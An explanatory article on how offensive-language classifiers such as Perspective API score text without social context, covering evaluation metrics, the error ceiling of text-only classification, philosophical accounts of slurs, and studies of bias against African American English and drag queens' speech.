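# Offensive language classifiers and missing social context: speaker, audience, setting, and what benchmark scores show

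## How a sentence-level classifier works and how it is scored

"You are an idiot" is an insult when a stranger posts it under somebody's comment on a news site, but a joke when sent to an old friend who has just locked the keys in the car. Offensive language classifiers are programs that pick out insulting, abusive or hateful messages, usually because a website receives more posts than its staff can read. Most of them would give these two messages the same score because they process only the words, which are identical. Researchers who work on missing social context study how often the circumstances of a message change whether it is judged offensive, and whether the usual tests of a classifier would reveal the resulting mistakes.

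A sentence-level classifier scores a single message for offensiveness from its text alone, even if the message is a paragraph long. It does not receive the social context, which includes who is speaking, whom they are addressing, who else is in the audience, how these people are related to one another, what was said earlier in the conversation, and where and when the conversation takes place.

### From message to decision

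The standard example is Perspective API, which Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017. (An API lets one program use another.) News publishers were an obvious market. According to Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, a team at the New York Times was reading about 11,000 comments a day before publication, and the paper had comments on only about 10 percent of its articles.

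A website sends the text of a comment to Perspective, which returns a toxicity score between 0 and 1 and, on request, scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat or identity attack. The toxicity score is meant to express how likely a reader is to perceive the comment as toxic. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study of how Jigsaw built and ran the service, points out that the score does not measure severity. A mild but obvious jibe can therefore score higher than a politely worded threat.

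The score has no effect on the comment until the site picks a threshold and attaches an action to it. The default threshold is 0.8 in the documentation of Coral, a commenting platform that Vox Media supplies to news sites. A commenter whose text exceeds the threshold sees a warning and may rewrite it. If the new version still scores too high, Coral withholds it and sends it to a queue, where a moderator sees the score and decides. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the gaming platform FACEIT attached warnings and bans to the score and let users appeal to a human, while the New York Times used it to order its moderators' queue and to approve the comments most likely to pass. A site can also leave a high-scoring comment up but make it less visible. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation, saying that such models always make some mistakes. The effect of a mistake depends on the system, since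 the same score could bring the friend's joke a warning and a short wait on one site and possibly a ban on another.

The classifier is trained on the judgments of raters, the people who label messages for a dataset. For Perspective's main model, Jigsaw paid crowd workers to rate comments, some of them from Wikipedia discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment without seeing the conversation it came from, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into a single label. In the version that Rieder and Skop describe, software then turned each word into a vector, a long list of numbers that places words of similar use close together, and a neural network converted the sequence of vectors into a score. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal weights, over the whole collection of comments, to shrink the difference between its scores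 and the raters' labels. The finished model's score roughly measures how much a new comment resembles comments that people have called toxic.

The probability that a comment with a given Perspective score is toxic depends on how common toxic comments are on the site. Jigsaw normalised the scores on a dataset in which half the comments were toxic, which Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, count among the tool's main defects as a measuring instrument. Suppose that a score of 0.8 is exactly right on such a dataset, so that four comments with that score are toxic for every one that is not. Now take an otherwise identical site where one comment in ten is toxic. It has nine inoffensive comments for each toxic one instead of one, so the odds that a comment scoring 0.8 is toxic drop from four to one to four to nine, a probability of about 31 percent. Vidgen, Staton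 and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, tested Perspective and another widely used classifier on tweets and found that the scores matched human judgement poorly until they were recalibrated. A site therefore has to test a threshold of 0.8 on its own comments and cannot assume that four flags in five will be correct.

### Offensive language, toxicity and hate speech

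Researchers have studied related categories under many names, including flaming, cyberbullying, harassment and microaggression. The boundaries between them are unclear, and the same name can have several definitions. Kiritchenko, Nejadgholi and Fraser (2020), in *Confronting Abusive Language Online*, note that some messages labelled as hate speech in one well-known dataset would not qualify under the definitions used for two others. Offensive language is the umbrella term for all insulting, abusive, toxic or hateful language.

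Toxicity is narrower. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* gives its most used definition: a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. A comment has to meet both parts of this definition, manner and effect, but the instructions to the crowd workers joined them with an "or", so rudeness alone was enough for a toxic label. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the model learned from labels that do not match the definition its users read. Whether a comment drives people away also depends on the reader. Several studies have found that toxic posts hold some readers' attention and draw longer chains of replies, so Hartmann and colleagues doubt the second part of the definition too.

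Hate speech is an attack on a person or group because of a characteristic such as race, religion or gender. "You are an idiot" may be toxic, but it is not hate speech. A courteous remark that women need to be protected rests on a stereotype about a group, though few readers may find it rude. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms?*, use such examples to argue that offence and hate are separate dimensions. Offence is an individual's reaction, and people take more offence when their own identity is at stake. Whether a statement is sexist or racist depends, on their account, on the norms and stereotypes of a society at a given time, and a reader's not being offended does not settle the question. They concede that the boundaries of such norms are unclear. Because offence and hate differ, a toxicity score cannot simply stand in for a measure of hate speech. Both also depend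 on context outside the text, which is the reader for offence and the surrounding culture for hate.

### Scoring the classifier against stored answers

Researchers usually test a classifier on messages that raters have labelled and that were not used in training. Each message's reference label, which many papers call the gold label, is typically the majority verdict of its raters. Reference-based evaluation means judging a system by how often it agrees with these labels. In a hypothetical test set of 1,000 messages, for example, 100 might be labelled "offensive" while the classifier flags 120.

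| | Labelled offensive | Labelled inoffensive | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the share of all messages on which the classifier and the label agree, (80 + 860) / 1,000 or 94 percent. A program that never flags anything would reach 90 percent on the same messages. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are offensive, 80 / 120 or 67 percent. Recall is the share of offensive messages that the classifier flags, 80 / 100 or 80 percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.73 here. The false-positive rate is the share of inoffensive messages that the classifier flags, 40 / 900 or 4.4 percent. One flag in three is wrong despite this low rate, because inoffensive messages far outnumber offensive ones.

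Changing the threshold changes all of these figures. If the site raises it so that the classifier flags 70 messages, 60 of them offensive, precision rises to 86 percent and recall falls to 60 percent. F1 hardly changes, at 0.71, even though the classifier now wrongly flags 10 messages instead of 40 and misses twice as many offensive ones. Precision also depends on prevalence, the share of all messages that are offensive, which is 10 percent in the example and may be quite different in real traffic.

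F1 can also be low when a classifier's scores and the human labels measure different things. Hartmann and colleagues cite work by Gervais, Dye and Chin, who compared Perspective's toxicity scores for tweets by members of the US Congress with human coding for political incivility. The best F1 they could get at any threshold was 0.33, so Perspective was poor at identifying political incivility, even though the concept sounds similar to toxicity.

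All five measures treat the reference label as correct. Jigsaw's toxicity model was an early example of the problem this can cause. It did well on the test data, and the team had checked the raters' labels for accuracy, but users found that it flagged harmless comments containing words for race, religion or gender. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* explains that a second audit traced the fault to the training set, where most comments containing these identity terms were labelled toxic. Even if each label was accurate, the model could still learn a false association between the terms and offence.

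### What the text leaves out

A sentence-level classifier receives only the text of a sentence, such as "You are an idiot." It has no information about who wrote the sentence, who it was addressed to, or who else may be reading. The writer and addressee may be old friends or strangers, and if the sentence contains a slur, the writer may belong to the group it targets. The classifier also lacks the earlier messages, in which the addressee may have said "I am an idiot" first. It doesn't have the place or date either, although norms differ between a gaming chat and a newspaper's comment section, and words become more or less offensive over time.

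A sentence-level classifier receives no context and assigns one score to each text, so at any given threshold it must treat all uses of that text alike, and better training cannot change this. If people use a phrase 100 times, 70 times as banter and 30 times as an insult, the classifier can pass them all and make 30 mistakes or flag them all and make 70. Even the best model would therefore make at least 30 mistakes. The minimum is close to zero for phrases that are almost always hostile or almost always harmless, so the importance of context depends on how common the mixed cases are. These mistakes may not show up when the classifier is scored against reference labels, because raters who see the phrase without its conversation cannot separate the banter from the insults either.

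Google's *Perspective Comment Analyzer API*, an early reference for programmers, lists optional fields for context: the article under discussion, the parent comment (the message being replied to) and an identifier for the community. The identifier was intended to support models fitted to each community's norms. Rieder and Skop nevertheless found that Perspective scored every text in isolation.

### Perspective's spread and closure

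By February 2021, Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, according to Jigsaw. It was free, and it took a piece of text without any context and returned one number in about a tenth of a second. Leaving out the context made it more convenient, since nobody had to collect or store anything about the people talking.

Researchers adopted Perspective for the same reasons. Hartmann and colleagues searched three bibliographic databases, followed up citations, and found 241 papers that had used it.

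| Use of Perspective | Papers |
|---|---:|
| Baseline against which to compare other classifiers | 83 |
| Evaluating large language models | 61 |
| Measurement in social science | 50 |
| Filtering training data | 29 |
| Critique of Perspective itself | 18 |

Well over half of these papers, 140 in all, used the score to measure or filter other material. Some researchers used it both to label data and to grade the models trained on those labels. Jigsaw also updated the model without version numbers that a study could specify and cite. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored a set of prompts in 2023, 49 percent of those previously classed as toxic were classed differently.

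Perspective ends on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to evolving AI capabilities and falling demand for a standalone tool of this kind, and it offers no direct help with migration. To preserve a record, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 datasets through Perspective between May and August 2026 and archived the scores of about 5.9 million texts.

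People are turning to LLM labelers, which are large language models used to label messages in place of a trained classifier or human raters. In a support thread, *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a contributor reports that customers of the forum software Discourse already use an AI triage feature that they can adapt to each community. A language model can accept a description of the setting or the whole conversation along with the message. If it receives only the message, it is a sentence-level classifier, and the minimum of 30 mistakes in the example above also applies to it.

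The new labelers also have weaknesses of their own. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tested both general models and models built for moderation on reclaimed slurs, which members of the targeted group use among themselves without hostility, and found low agreement with human judgements throughout. Adding definitions to the prompt improved some verdicts and worsened others. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Vance (2026) compared seven LLM labelers with the majority votes of crowd raters on 1.25 million news comments and five other collections. The models tended to label second-person address as toxic, a bias large enough to alter established findings about how toxic conversations grow and spread.

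## Why the words alone do not settle whether a message offends

Treating the word "you" as a sign of toxicity leads to mistakes because people use it to thank, advise and tease each other as well as to insult each other. Most words have a similar range of uses. Philosophers and linguists have long studied how a sentence with one fixed meaning can do different things on different occasions, and their work explains what a classifier lacks when it receives only the sentence.

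### What people do with a sentence

In his theory of speech acts, published in 1962, the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three sides of an utterance. The locution is the sentence with its ordinary meaning. The illocution is the act the speaker performs by uttering it, such as warning, joking or insulting. The perlocution is its effect on the hearers, who may laugh or feel humiliated. "You are an idiot" is the same locution under a news article and in a chat between friends, but the illocution changes from insult to teasing. The perlocution may not match the illocution, since a speaker can mean to tease and still hurt someone. A sentence-level classifier receives only the locution, but moderators usually care about the illocution (did this person attack somebody?) or the perlocution (did the remark drive somebody away?).

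Speakers can mean more than they say. The philosopher Paul Grice assumed that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, relevant, clear and as informative as the occasion requires. When a remark plainly breaks one of these expectations, hearers look for a further meaning that would make sense of it, which Grice called a conversational implicature. *The Importance of Modeling Social Factors of Language* (Hovy and Yang, 2021) gives the example "Take your time, I love waiting for you." Hardly anyone loves waiting, so the hearer infers sarcasm. But that inference depends on the situation. The remark is a reproach when said to a colleague who is forty minutes late, but someone newly in love might mean it sincerely.

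Using a word also differs from mentioning it. "Jonas is an idiot" uses the word to describe Jonas, while "'Idiot' has five letters" only mentions it. People who report abuse, or teach about it, often have to mention the abuser's words. Quotation marks help a classifier recognise such cases, but writers can leave them out, and in reported speech it can be unclear whose word is being used. Antony (2025), in *A Defense of Lexical Accounts of Slurs*, discusses the sentence "Draco said that Hermione is a mudblood", in which "mudblood" is a slur from the Harry Potter novels for wizards with non-wizard parents. The sentence alone doesn't show whether the speaker is repeating Draco's word or paraphrasing him and choosing the slur independently.

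Castelle's *The Linguistic Ideologies of Deep Abusive Language Classification* traces how research on politeness shifted its focus from wording to the interaction between people. In 1987 Brown and Levinson concentrated on wording and described politeness as a set of strategies for protecting "face", the image of themselves that people present to others. Culpeper's 1996 study of impoliteness gave more weight to the interaction, and Mills argued in 2003 that people in dominant positions decide what counts as impolite. If impoliteness arises in the interaction, the old friend's laugh is part of what makes "You are an idiot" a joke, and no analysis of the words alone could have predicted that laugh with certainty.

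### Seven social factors and a theory of language

Hovy and Yang sort the missing information into seven factors: the speaker, the receiver, the relation between them, the context (including the platform, occasion and topic), social norms, culture and ideology, and people's goals in speaking. The factors overlap. Slurs that close friends exchange as jokes, for example, involve at least the speaker, the receiver and their relation. To show how much context matters, Hovy and Yang imagine someone saying, unprompted, that they have never smuggled live animals in their underwear. This would raise suspicion, but it would be a reasonable answer to someone who had just asked about a hidden parrot.

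A reader's past experience also affects how hostile a sentence seems, according to *Automatic Identification of Harmful, Aggressive, Abusive, and Offensive Language on the Web* (Balayn, Yang and colleagues, 2021), a survey of psychological and computer science research. For example, people who often face racial prejudice may perceive hate speech more strongly. A system that receives the whole conversation would still lack information about the reader's past.

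Castelle criticizes the beliefs about language behind the usual design of a classifier. Anthropologists call such a set of beliefs a language ideology, a neutral term. One such belief is that words have stable meanings and that people speak mainly to convey information. Early neural classifiers fitted this belief closely because they gave every word a fixed vector. Current language models adjust a word's representation to the words around it, so that part of the criticism applies less to them. The rest still applies wherever researchers take an utterance out of a conversation, label it, and train a program to predict the label as though it were a property of the utterance.

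Castelle also trained two kinds of neural network on several collections of messages, including comments from Wikipedia and from StackOverflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Raters had labelled the Wikipedia comments one at a time, and both networks found 76 percent of the offensive ones. On StackOverflow the labels were flags that users had set while reading the discussions, and the networks found only 19 and 22 percent of the comments flagged as rude or offensive. Castelle then showed three raters 100 of the flagged comments that the networks had missed, without the discussions. Eleven were offensive to at least two of the raters. The others included a request to post code instead of screenshots and a correction of somebody's grammar.

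A curt correction may well humiliate a beginner who has already apologised twice, so the result fits the view that the offence arose in the exchange. The result does not test that view directly, because nobody showed the raters the discussions to see whether they would change their minds. Some users may also have flagged comments by mistake or out of pique. In one of the missed comments, a user told another that he deserved unlimited upvotes, which could have been sarcasm or a compliment flagged by mistake. The flags were also incomplete. Both networks picked out 23 comments that no user had flagged, and Castelle considered only two clearly harmless.

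### Modelling what a message implies

Readers can infer some implied meaning from a sentence and general knowledge of the society it was written in. "We shouldn't lower our standards to hire more women" has no rude word in it, but most listeners will understand that the speaker thinks women are less qualified. This is the leading example in *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019), an early attempt to make programs spell out such implications. A Social Bias Frame replaces the single toxicity label with several entries: whether the post could offend anyone, whether the author seems to have intended offence, whether the content is sexual, which group (if any) it targets, what it implies about that group in plain words, and whether the author seems to belong to that group.

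Sap and colleagues had three crowd workers from the United States or Canada fill in a frame for each of 44,671 posts from Reddit, Twitter and sites known for hate. The frame recorded details including whether the post was offensive, whether it targeted a group, and what it implied. They then trained GPT-2, a language model from 2019, to produce the frames. It reached an F1 of 0.79 on offensiveness and 0.70 on whether a post targeted a group. The implications it wrote were often stock stereotypes with little connection to the post. For a joke that relied on the stereotype that black people are good at basketball, it generated a general insult that did not mention basketball.

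GPT-2 is tiny by current standards, so its poor explanations are weak evidence about today's models. Its results on the author's group membership are more informative. On the test posts, it never predicted that an author belonged to the targeted group. The workers had marked this in fewer than 5 percent of cases, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance. The rarity of such posts explains part of the difficulty, but the workers and the model also had no information about the authors beyond the posts. A successor, COBRA frames, adds a description of the situation.

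### Three definitions of the target

Most classifiers model the target as y = f(x), where x is the text and y is the label or score. A context-aware classifier uses y = f(x, C), where C is the context. *Toxicity Is a Property of Communicative Events* (Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi, 2025) defines toxicity as a property of an event (x, C, a), in which an audience a interprets the text x in the context C. The audience may be a single reader or a whole community.

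| Target | Question for the system | What can change the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| y = f(x) | Is this text offensive? | The wording |
| y = f(x, C) | Is this text offensive in this situation? | The wording or the situation |
| (x, C, a) | Does this text, in this situation, harm this audience? | The wording, the situation or the audience |

Suppose somebody makes a joke in a group chat about drowning, and one of the eleven people who read it has just lost a brother that way. If the label depends only on the message and its context, y = f(x, C), the joke still has one correct label, and the context only helps the system find it. If the label also depends on the reader, (x, C, a), the correct answer for the bereaved reader differs from the answer for the other ten. One could keep the older formula by including the reader in C, so the disagreement is less about notation than about whether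 a message in its situation has a single correct label.

The Contextual Stress Framework, which Berezin and colleagues build on this definition, requires two measurements for each audience. One is ν, the degree to which the audience perceives the message as breaking relevant norms. The other is σ, the degree of stress that its interpretation of the message causes. Both run from 0 to 1. A function g combines them into a toxicity contribution:

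τ = g(ν, σ)

The function must not fall when either measurement rises, and it must be zero when either is zero. Both the product νσ and the smaller of the two numbers meet these conditions. A profane message in Chinese to somebody who reads no Chinese scores zero, however hostile the sender, because the recipient neither perceives a violation nor feels stress. A flirtatious joke that its author considers a compliment can score high if the recipient finds it inappropriate and distressing. Necessary bad news also scores zero if it causes stress without breaking a norm.

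The score for a whole audience is a weighted average of the individual contributions, T = Σ wₐτ, with weights that add up to 1. In the drowning example, if the bereaved reader has ν = 0.8 and σ = 0.9 and each of the others has ν = 0.2 and σ = 0.1, multiplying ν by σ gives contributions of 0.72 and 0.02. The group score is then 0.08 with equal weights, but 0.37 if the bereaved reader receives half of the total weight. Using the smaller of ν and σ instead of their product raises these scores to 0.16 and 0.45. The framework leaves the weights and the method of combining ν and σ to whoever applies it, so two scores are comparable only if the choices behind both are known.

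Berezin and colleagues would keep existing classifiers. They regard a text-only score as an estimate of ν under an assumed or average context, which is useful where that context applies.

### Whose stress counts, and how to measure it

Suppose a man mentions his husband on a gardening forum, and a hostile reader finds this indecent and becomes truly upset. With ν = 0.9 and σ = 0.8, the contribution is 0.72, the same as for the bereaved reader. The definition does not require the reader to be reasonable, because ν measures perceived violation. Berezin and colleagues say that they are modelling social interpretation, not moral truth. They also separate the measurement from the decision to remove a post, and require the operator to state which norms and whose perspective the score represents. An operator could therefore give the hostile reader little weight. That would protect the gardener,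 but the operator would have to judge whose reaction deserves weight, which measuring stress cannot determine.

The reverse case is a racist speech to a hall full of racists. Nobody present feels any stress, so the event scores zero for that audience even though the speech may encourage violence. The operator can avoid this by counting members of the targeted group as part of the audience, but then the score is an estimate of how absent people would react. Cercas Curry and colleagues' distinction between offence and hate settles both cases more simply, because the gardener's remark contains no stereotype and the speech does. The stress framework is thus a more convincing account of offence than of hate speech.

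Stress is also hard to observe. Hormone levels are a fairly direct measure, but testing them requires samples from the body. Heart rate and skin response are easier to record, and a smartwatch can collect some of these signals, but a raised pulse may have nothing to do with the message. Platforms can most easily observe behaviour, such as angry replies or withdrawal from a discussion. However, a person who stops replying may be hurt or may have left for an unrelated reason, and opponents of a post can organise a wave of complaints without feeling any distress. Berezin and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to attribute stress to a particular message, and insist that missing evidence should be treated as uncertainty rather than as proof that no harm occurred. They also warn that systems that monitor stress could become a pretext for surveillance.

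A site that checks comments before publication has no reactions to observe. It must predict the stress a comment would cause, presumably from reactions to earlier messages, so it again needs recorded judgements to learn from.

### The ceiling on a text-only system

The argument against relying on text alone holds even without this framework. Any text-only classifier will make at least 30 mistakes on the phrase that people use 70 times as banter and 30 times as an insult, and the same problem arises with any wording that is offensive in only some of its uses.

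Let p be the share of a text's uses that offend. A classifier that always flags the text is wrong in a share 1 − p of cases, and one that always passes it is wrong in a share p. The lowest possible error rate on that text is therefore min(p, 1 − p), the smaller of the two. Flagging at random does not lower it, because a classifier that flags the text with probability q has an expected error rate of q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, which always lies between p and 1 − p. Across all texts, the lowest possible error rate is the average of min(p, 1 − p), weighted by how often people write each text. Statisticians call this the Bayes error, and the highest possible accuracy is 1 minus the Bayes error.

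The following numbers are invented. A site receives 10,000 messages of three kinds, and every text of a given kind has the same p.

| Kind of text | Messages | Share offensive | Best decision | Unavoidable mistakes |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|
| Nearly always harmless | 8,900 | 1% | Pass | 89 |
| Openly hostile | 500 | 96% | Flag | 20 |
| Mixed | 600 | 40% | Pass | 240 |
| Total | 10,000 | 8.1% | | 349 |

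The best text-only classifier is 96.5 percent accurate, but it finds only 480 of the 809 offensive messages, or 59 percent. More than two thirds of its mistakes fall on the 6 percent of messages with mixed texts. Site operators who worry more about missed abuse could flag the mixed texts too, which would replace 240 misses with 360 false alarms.

More training data or a larger model can remove mistakes above the minimum of 349, but cannot lower that minimum. The removable mistakes include those that Castelle's networks made on Wikipedia comments, where most of the offensive comments they missed had unconventional spelling.

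Context lowers the minimum number of mistakes if it separates offensive uses from harmless ones. Suppose that half of the 600 mixed messages are sent between friends, where 10 percent offend, and half between strangers, where 70 percent do. A system with this information would allow the friends' messages, making 30 mistakes, and flag the strangers', making 90. Its total would be 120 mistakes, compared with 240 without the information. If 40 percent of the messages offended in both groups, knowing about the friendship would not prevent any mistakes.

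A well-calibrated score does not remove the ceiling on the accuracy of decisions made from text alone. If a score of 0.4 is exactly right, 40% of the messages that receive it are offensive, and the site must still decide what to do with each one. The site can, however, use the score to send uncertain cases to a moderator, who is not limited to the text because they can open the conversation.

The argument is strongest for short messages. A long post often describes its own circumstances, and the same 200 words rarely appear twice. For such a post, p refers to the situations in which the text might plausibly appear, and nobody can simply count these.

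### Words that seem to offend in every use

Slurs are the words most likely to have no harmless uses. Stojnić and Lepore (2025), in *The Evolving Understanding of Slurs*, argue that slurs still offend in contexts that cancel ordinary meaning. "Mary is not Italian" does not attribute being Italian to anyone, but "Hermione is not a mudblood" still offends. A sentence that mentions the word only to count its letters also offends. Even an accidental resemblance to a slur can offend. Krispy Kreme withdrew an advertisement in Australia and apologised after replacing two letters of "congratulations" with doughnuts, which made part of the word resemble a racial slur.

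Philosophers disagree about why slurs offend. Hom (2025) argues in *Inflammatory Content* that the insult is part of the word's meaning. On his account, a slur sorts people according to a racist scheme, and even a denial that uses the slur forces hearers to think in terms of that scheme and suggests that the speaker accepts it. Luvell Anderson and Ernest Lepore proposed in 2013 that slurs offend because they are prohibited words and any occurrence breaks the prohibition. Their view, prohibitionism, easily explains why slurs offend even when quoted. Critics object that people usually prohibit a word because something is already wrong with it.

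Lepore, formerly a prohibitionist, now argues with Stojnić that a slur's sting comes from its articulation, meaning its sound or spelling. They point out that a speaker can say "Hermione is a mudblood, and I love mudbloods!" without contradiction, so contempt cannot be part of the meaning, yet the remark still stings. Hom replies that competent speakers need not know everything a word means, just as people used "water" correctly before anybody knew its chemistry. Antony traces the offence to the word's history of oppression and says that a sound hurts because hearers recognise the word. She recalls that the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser was locked up after asking a New York policeman "Who do you think you are, Kant?" The officer took offence because he mistook the name for an obscenity.

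The articulation account suits a text-only classifier best, because a program can match spelling. But if any of these accounts is right that a slur can offend in every use, then for some texts p is close to 1 and the unavoidable error is close to zero. The ceiling argument would not apply to those texts, and the claim that no words are offensive in themselves would be hard to defend. Collecting context about such messages would do little to improve a classifier that only predicts whether somebody will be offended.

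However, public incidents cannot establish that p is so high, because they show only that some people took offence on some occasion. Stojnić and Lepore describe students' outrage at an instructor who explained a common Mandarin filler word that sounds like the N-word, but Mandarin speakers say it constantly without offending anybody. Whether a word that sounds like a slur offends therefore depends heavily on who is listening. Antony also thinks that a slur causes a different kind of feeling when a prosecutor quotes it apologetically than when someone uses it hatefully.

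How well a classifier can do from the words alone depends on what it is meant to detect. Stojnić and Lepore themselves deny that every occurrence of a slur is a transgression, and they reject blanket censorship. Suppose 100 posts each consist of the same slur and nothing else. In 60 the author is attacking somebody, in 25 members of the group are joking with each other, and in 15 the author is answering a question about which word led to a ban. A classifier that sees only the text has to give all 100 posts the same label. If 95 of them sting somebody, it can make as few as 5 mistakes when detecting posts that sting, but it will make at least 40 when detecting attacks.

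These accounts also don't help with offensive messages that contain no slur, such as the remark about hiring standards. Hom notes that racists have used "Monday" as code for the N-word. Nearly every use of "Monday" is innocent, so the best text-only classifier labels the word on its own as inoffensive. Its error rate is close to zero, but it misses every hostile use.

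## Who is speaking: reclaimed slurs, dialect and in-group speech

A text-only classifier judges a word by its most common use, so it passes "Monday" and flags friendly uses of a mostly hostile word. If 85 percent of a slur's uses are attacks, the best text-only classifier flags every use, including the greetings and jokes that members of the targeted group exchange. Most of the messages it wrongly flags then come from the people it is supposed to protect.

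### How friendly uses inherit a hostile score

Suppose that 1,000 messages in a training set contain a certain slur, and that 850 are attacks and 150 are friendly talk within the group it targets. Raters label all the attacks offensive. They also label 100 of the friendly messages offensive, because they see each message alone and cannot tell who wrote it. As a result, 95 percent of the messages are labelled offensive. Training fits the classifier's scores to these labels, so the slur sharply raises the score of any message that contains it. Other words in a message can lower its score, but a two-word greeting that includes the slur has only one other word.

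A site then installs the classifier. Members of the group write 1,000 of the site's 10,000 inoffensive messages, and 190 of those 1,000 contain the slur. If the classifier flags all 190 and no other inoffensive messages, its false-positive rate is 19 percent for the group, zero for everyone else and 1.9 percent for the site as a whole. An operator who looks only at the overall rate will conclude that false positives are rare.

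A dialect can suffer in the same way without any slurs. In African American English, a dialect common among African Americans but not limited to them, "his ass" can simply mean "him". Perspective nevertheless gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.95, while "I saw him yesterday" scored below 0.1. The example comes from Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, who looked for the same pattern in two large collections of labelled tweets. (Maarten Sap also led the work on Social Bias Frames.)

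### African American English in two collections of tweets

The first collection, by Davidson and colleagues, had 24,783 tweets that crowd workers had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither. The second, by Founta and colleagues, had 99,996 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Neither included the writers' dialects, so Sap and colleagues estimated them with a program trained on 60 million tweets with known locations and on US census data. The program gives the probabilities that a tweet is in African American English and that it is in "white-aligned" English.

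The more a tweet looked like African American English, the more often the workers had labelled it offensive (a correlation of 0.42 in the first collection) or abusive (0.355 in the second). Sap and colleagues then removed the tweets containing each word in turn, to see whether a single word explained the correlations. Nearly all of them remained. The exception was in the second collection, where the weaker correlation between the dialect and the label "hateful" fell from 0.141 to 0.047 when they removed the tweets containing a reclaimed form of the N-word.

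They also trained a neural classifier on each collection and tested it on tweets it had not seen.

| Collection and measure | African American English | White-aligned English |
|---|---:|---:|
| Davidson: accuracy | 94.3% | 87.5% |
| Davidson: false-positive rate for "offensive" | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Founta: accuracy | 81.4% | 82.7% |
| Founta: false-positive rate for "abusive" | 26.0% | 4.5% |

On the Davidson tweets, the classifier was more accurate for African American English, yet it wrongly called almost half of the inoffensive tweets in that dialect offensive. This can happen when raters have labelled nearly all the tweets in a dialect offensive. If 950 of 1,000 tweets have that label, a classifier that misses 34 of them and wrongly flags 23 of the other 50 makes only 57 mistakes. Its accuracy is 94.3 percent, but its false-positive rate is 46 percent. A benchmark that reports only accuracy,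 even separately for each group, could therefore fail to show this bias.

When a worker mislabeled a friendly tweet as an insult and the classifier made the same mistake, the test scored the classifier as correct, so the actual false-positive rates may be higher than the measured ones.

Sap and colleagues next ran both classifiers on tweets without toxicity labels. In a collection of 56 million tweets, the Davidson classifier gave those in African American English an average probability of 38.7 percent of being offensive, against 18.5 percent for those in white-aligned English. In another collection, from 4,132 people who had reported their race in a survey, the averages were 20.0 percent for African American authors and 13.5 percent for white authors. The smaller gap is unsurprising, since many African Americans write in the dialect only sometimes or not at all.

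A difference in average scores is evidence of bias only if the average tweet is equally toxic in both dialects. Sap and colleagues state this assumption and say that testing it would require a deep understanding of each community's norms. The correlation between Perspective's toxicity scores and African American English also varied with the sample. It was 0.31 and 0.45 in the two labelled collections, but only 0.056 in a random sample of the 56 million tweets. Davidson and colleagues had searched for tweets containing terms from an online hate speech database, so their collection had far more strong language than ordinary tweets do.

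### Telling raters who probably wrote the tweet

Sap and colleagues tested whether workers would choose different labels if they knew more about who wrote the tweets. They used 1,351 tweets from the two collections and three groups of workers, with five judgements per tweet in each group. The first group, of 110 workers, saw only the text. The second, of 143, also saw the tweet's estimated dialect. The third, of 81, saw a statement about the author's likely race, which was guessed from the dialect. Each worker said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone, answering yes, maybe or no.

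| "Yes" answers for tweets in African American English | Text only | Likely dialect shown | Likely race shown |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Could offend someone | 42.5% | 33.1% | 30.1% |
| Offends me | 26.9% | 23.2% | 18.0% |

With "yes" counted as 1, "maybe" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, the average for "could offend someone" fell from 0.55 to 0.44 in both groups that received information about the author. The average for "offends me" fell from 0.33 to 0.25 among workers who saw the author's likely race, but the drop among those who saw the dialect was too small to distinguish from chance.

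The tweets were the same in all three groups, so the information or the instructions that came with it must have changed the answers, but the experiment cannot separate the two. The instructions in both informed groups explained that certain words are usually less toxic when members of a minority use them, and gave examples that African Americans consider harmless. Some workers may have understood a tweet better, while others may have followed the hint or wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced, a possibility Sap and colleagues mention. About three quarters of the workers were white, and raters' identities can also affect their labels.

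Even if every changed answer reflected better understanding, many tweets kept their label, and 30 percent of the answers were still "yes" when workers knew the author's likely race. Sap and colleagues did not train a classifier on the new labels. A text-only classifier trained on them would probably give tweets in the dialect lower scores overall, but the ceiling on its accuracy would remain.

### Drag queens and white nationalists

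Perspective also had difficulty with offensive words that were not meant or taken as insults. Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021), in *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens*, used it to compare the tweets of prominent drag queens in the United States with those of other accounts, including white nationalists. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts had higher toxicity levels than the white nationalists'. Dias Oliva and colleagues read the tweets and found that words that usually sound offensive had other meanings among LGBTQ people. For example, the drag queen Darienne Lake congratulated a friend on a television appearance by writing "So proud of this bitch."

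The comparison combines two kinds of mistake. A high score for Lake's congratulations is a false alarm under any sensible definition of toxicity, but a low score for a politely worded racist tweet may be a mistake only if someone uses the score to find hate speech. Scores for whole accounts also don't show how many tweets a site would have removed, because that depends on the site's threshold. The study is good evidence that a toxicity score does not rank speakers by how dangerous they are to others, but weaker evidence about how often a site would remove a drag queen's tweets.

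Perspective's mistakes may outlast it, because researchers also used it to filter language models' training text. If a filter removes friendly uses of a slur, hostile uses make up a larger share of the ones left to train the next model.

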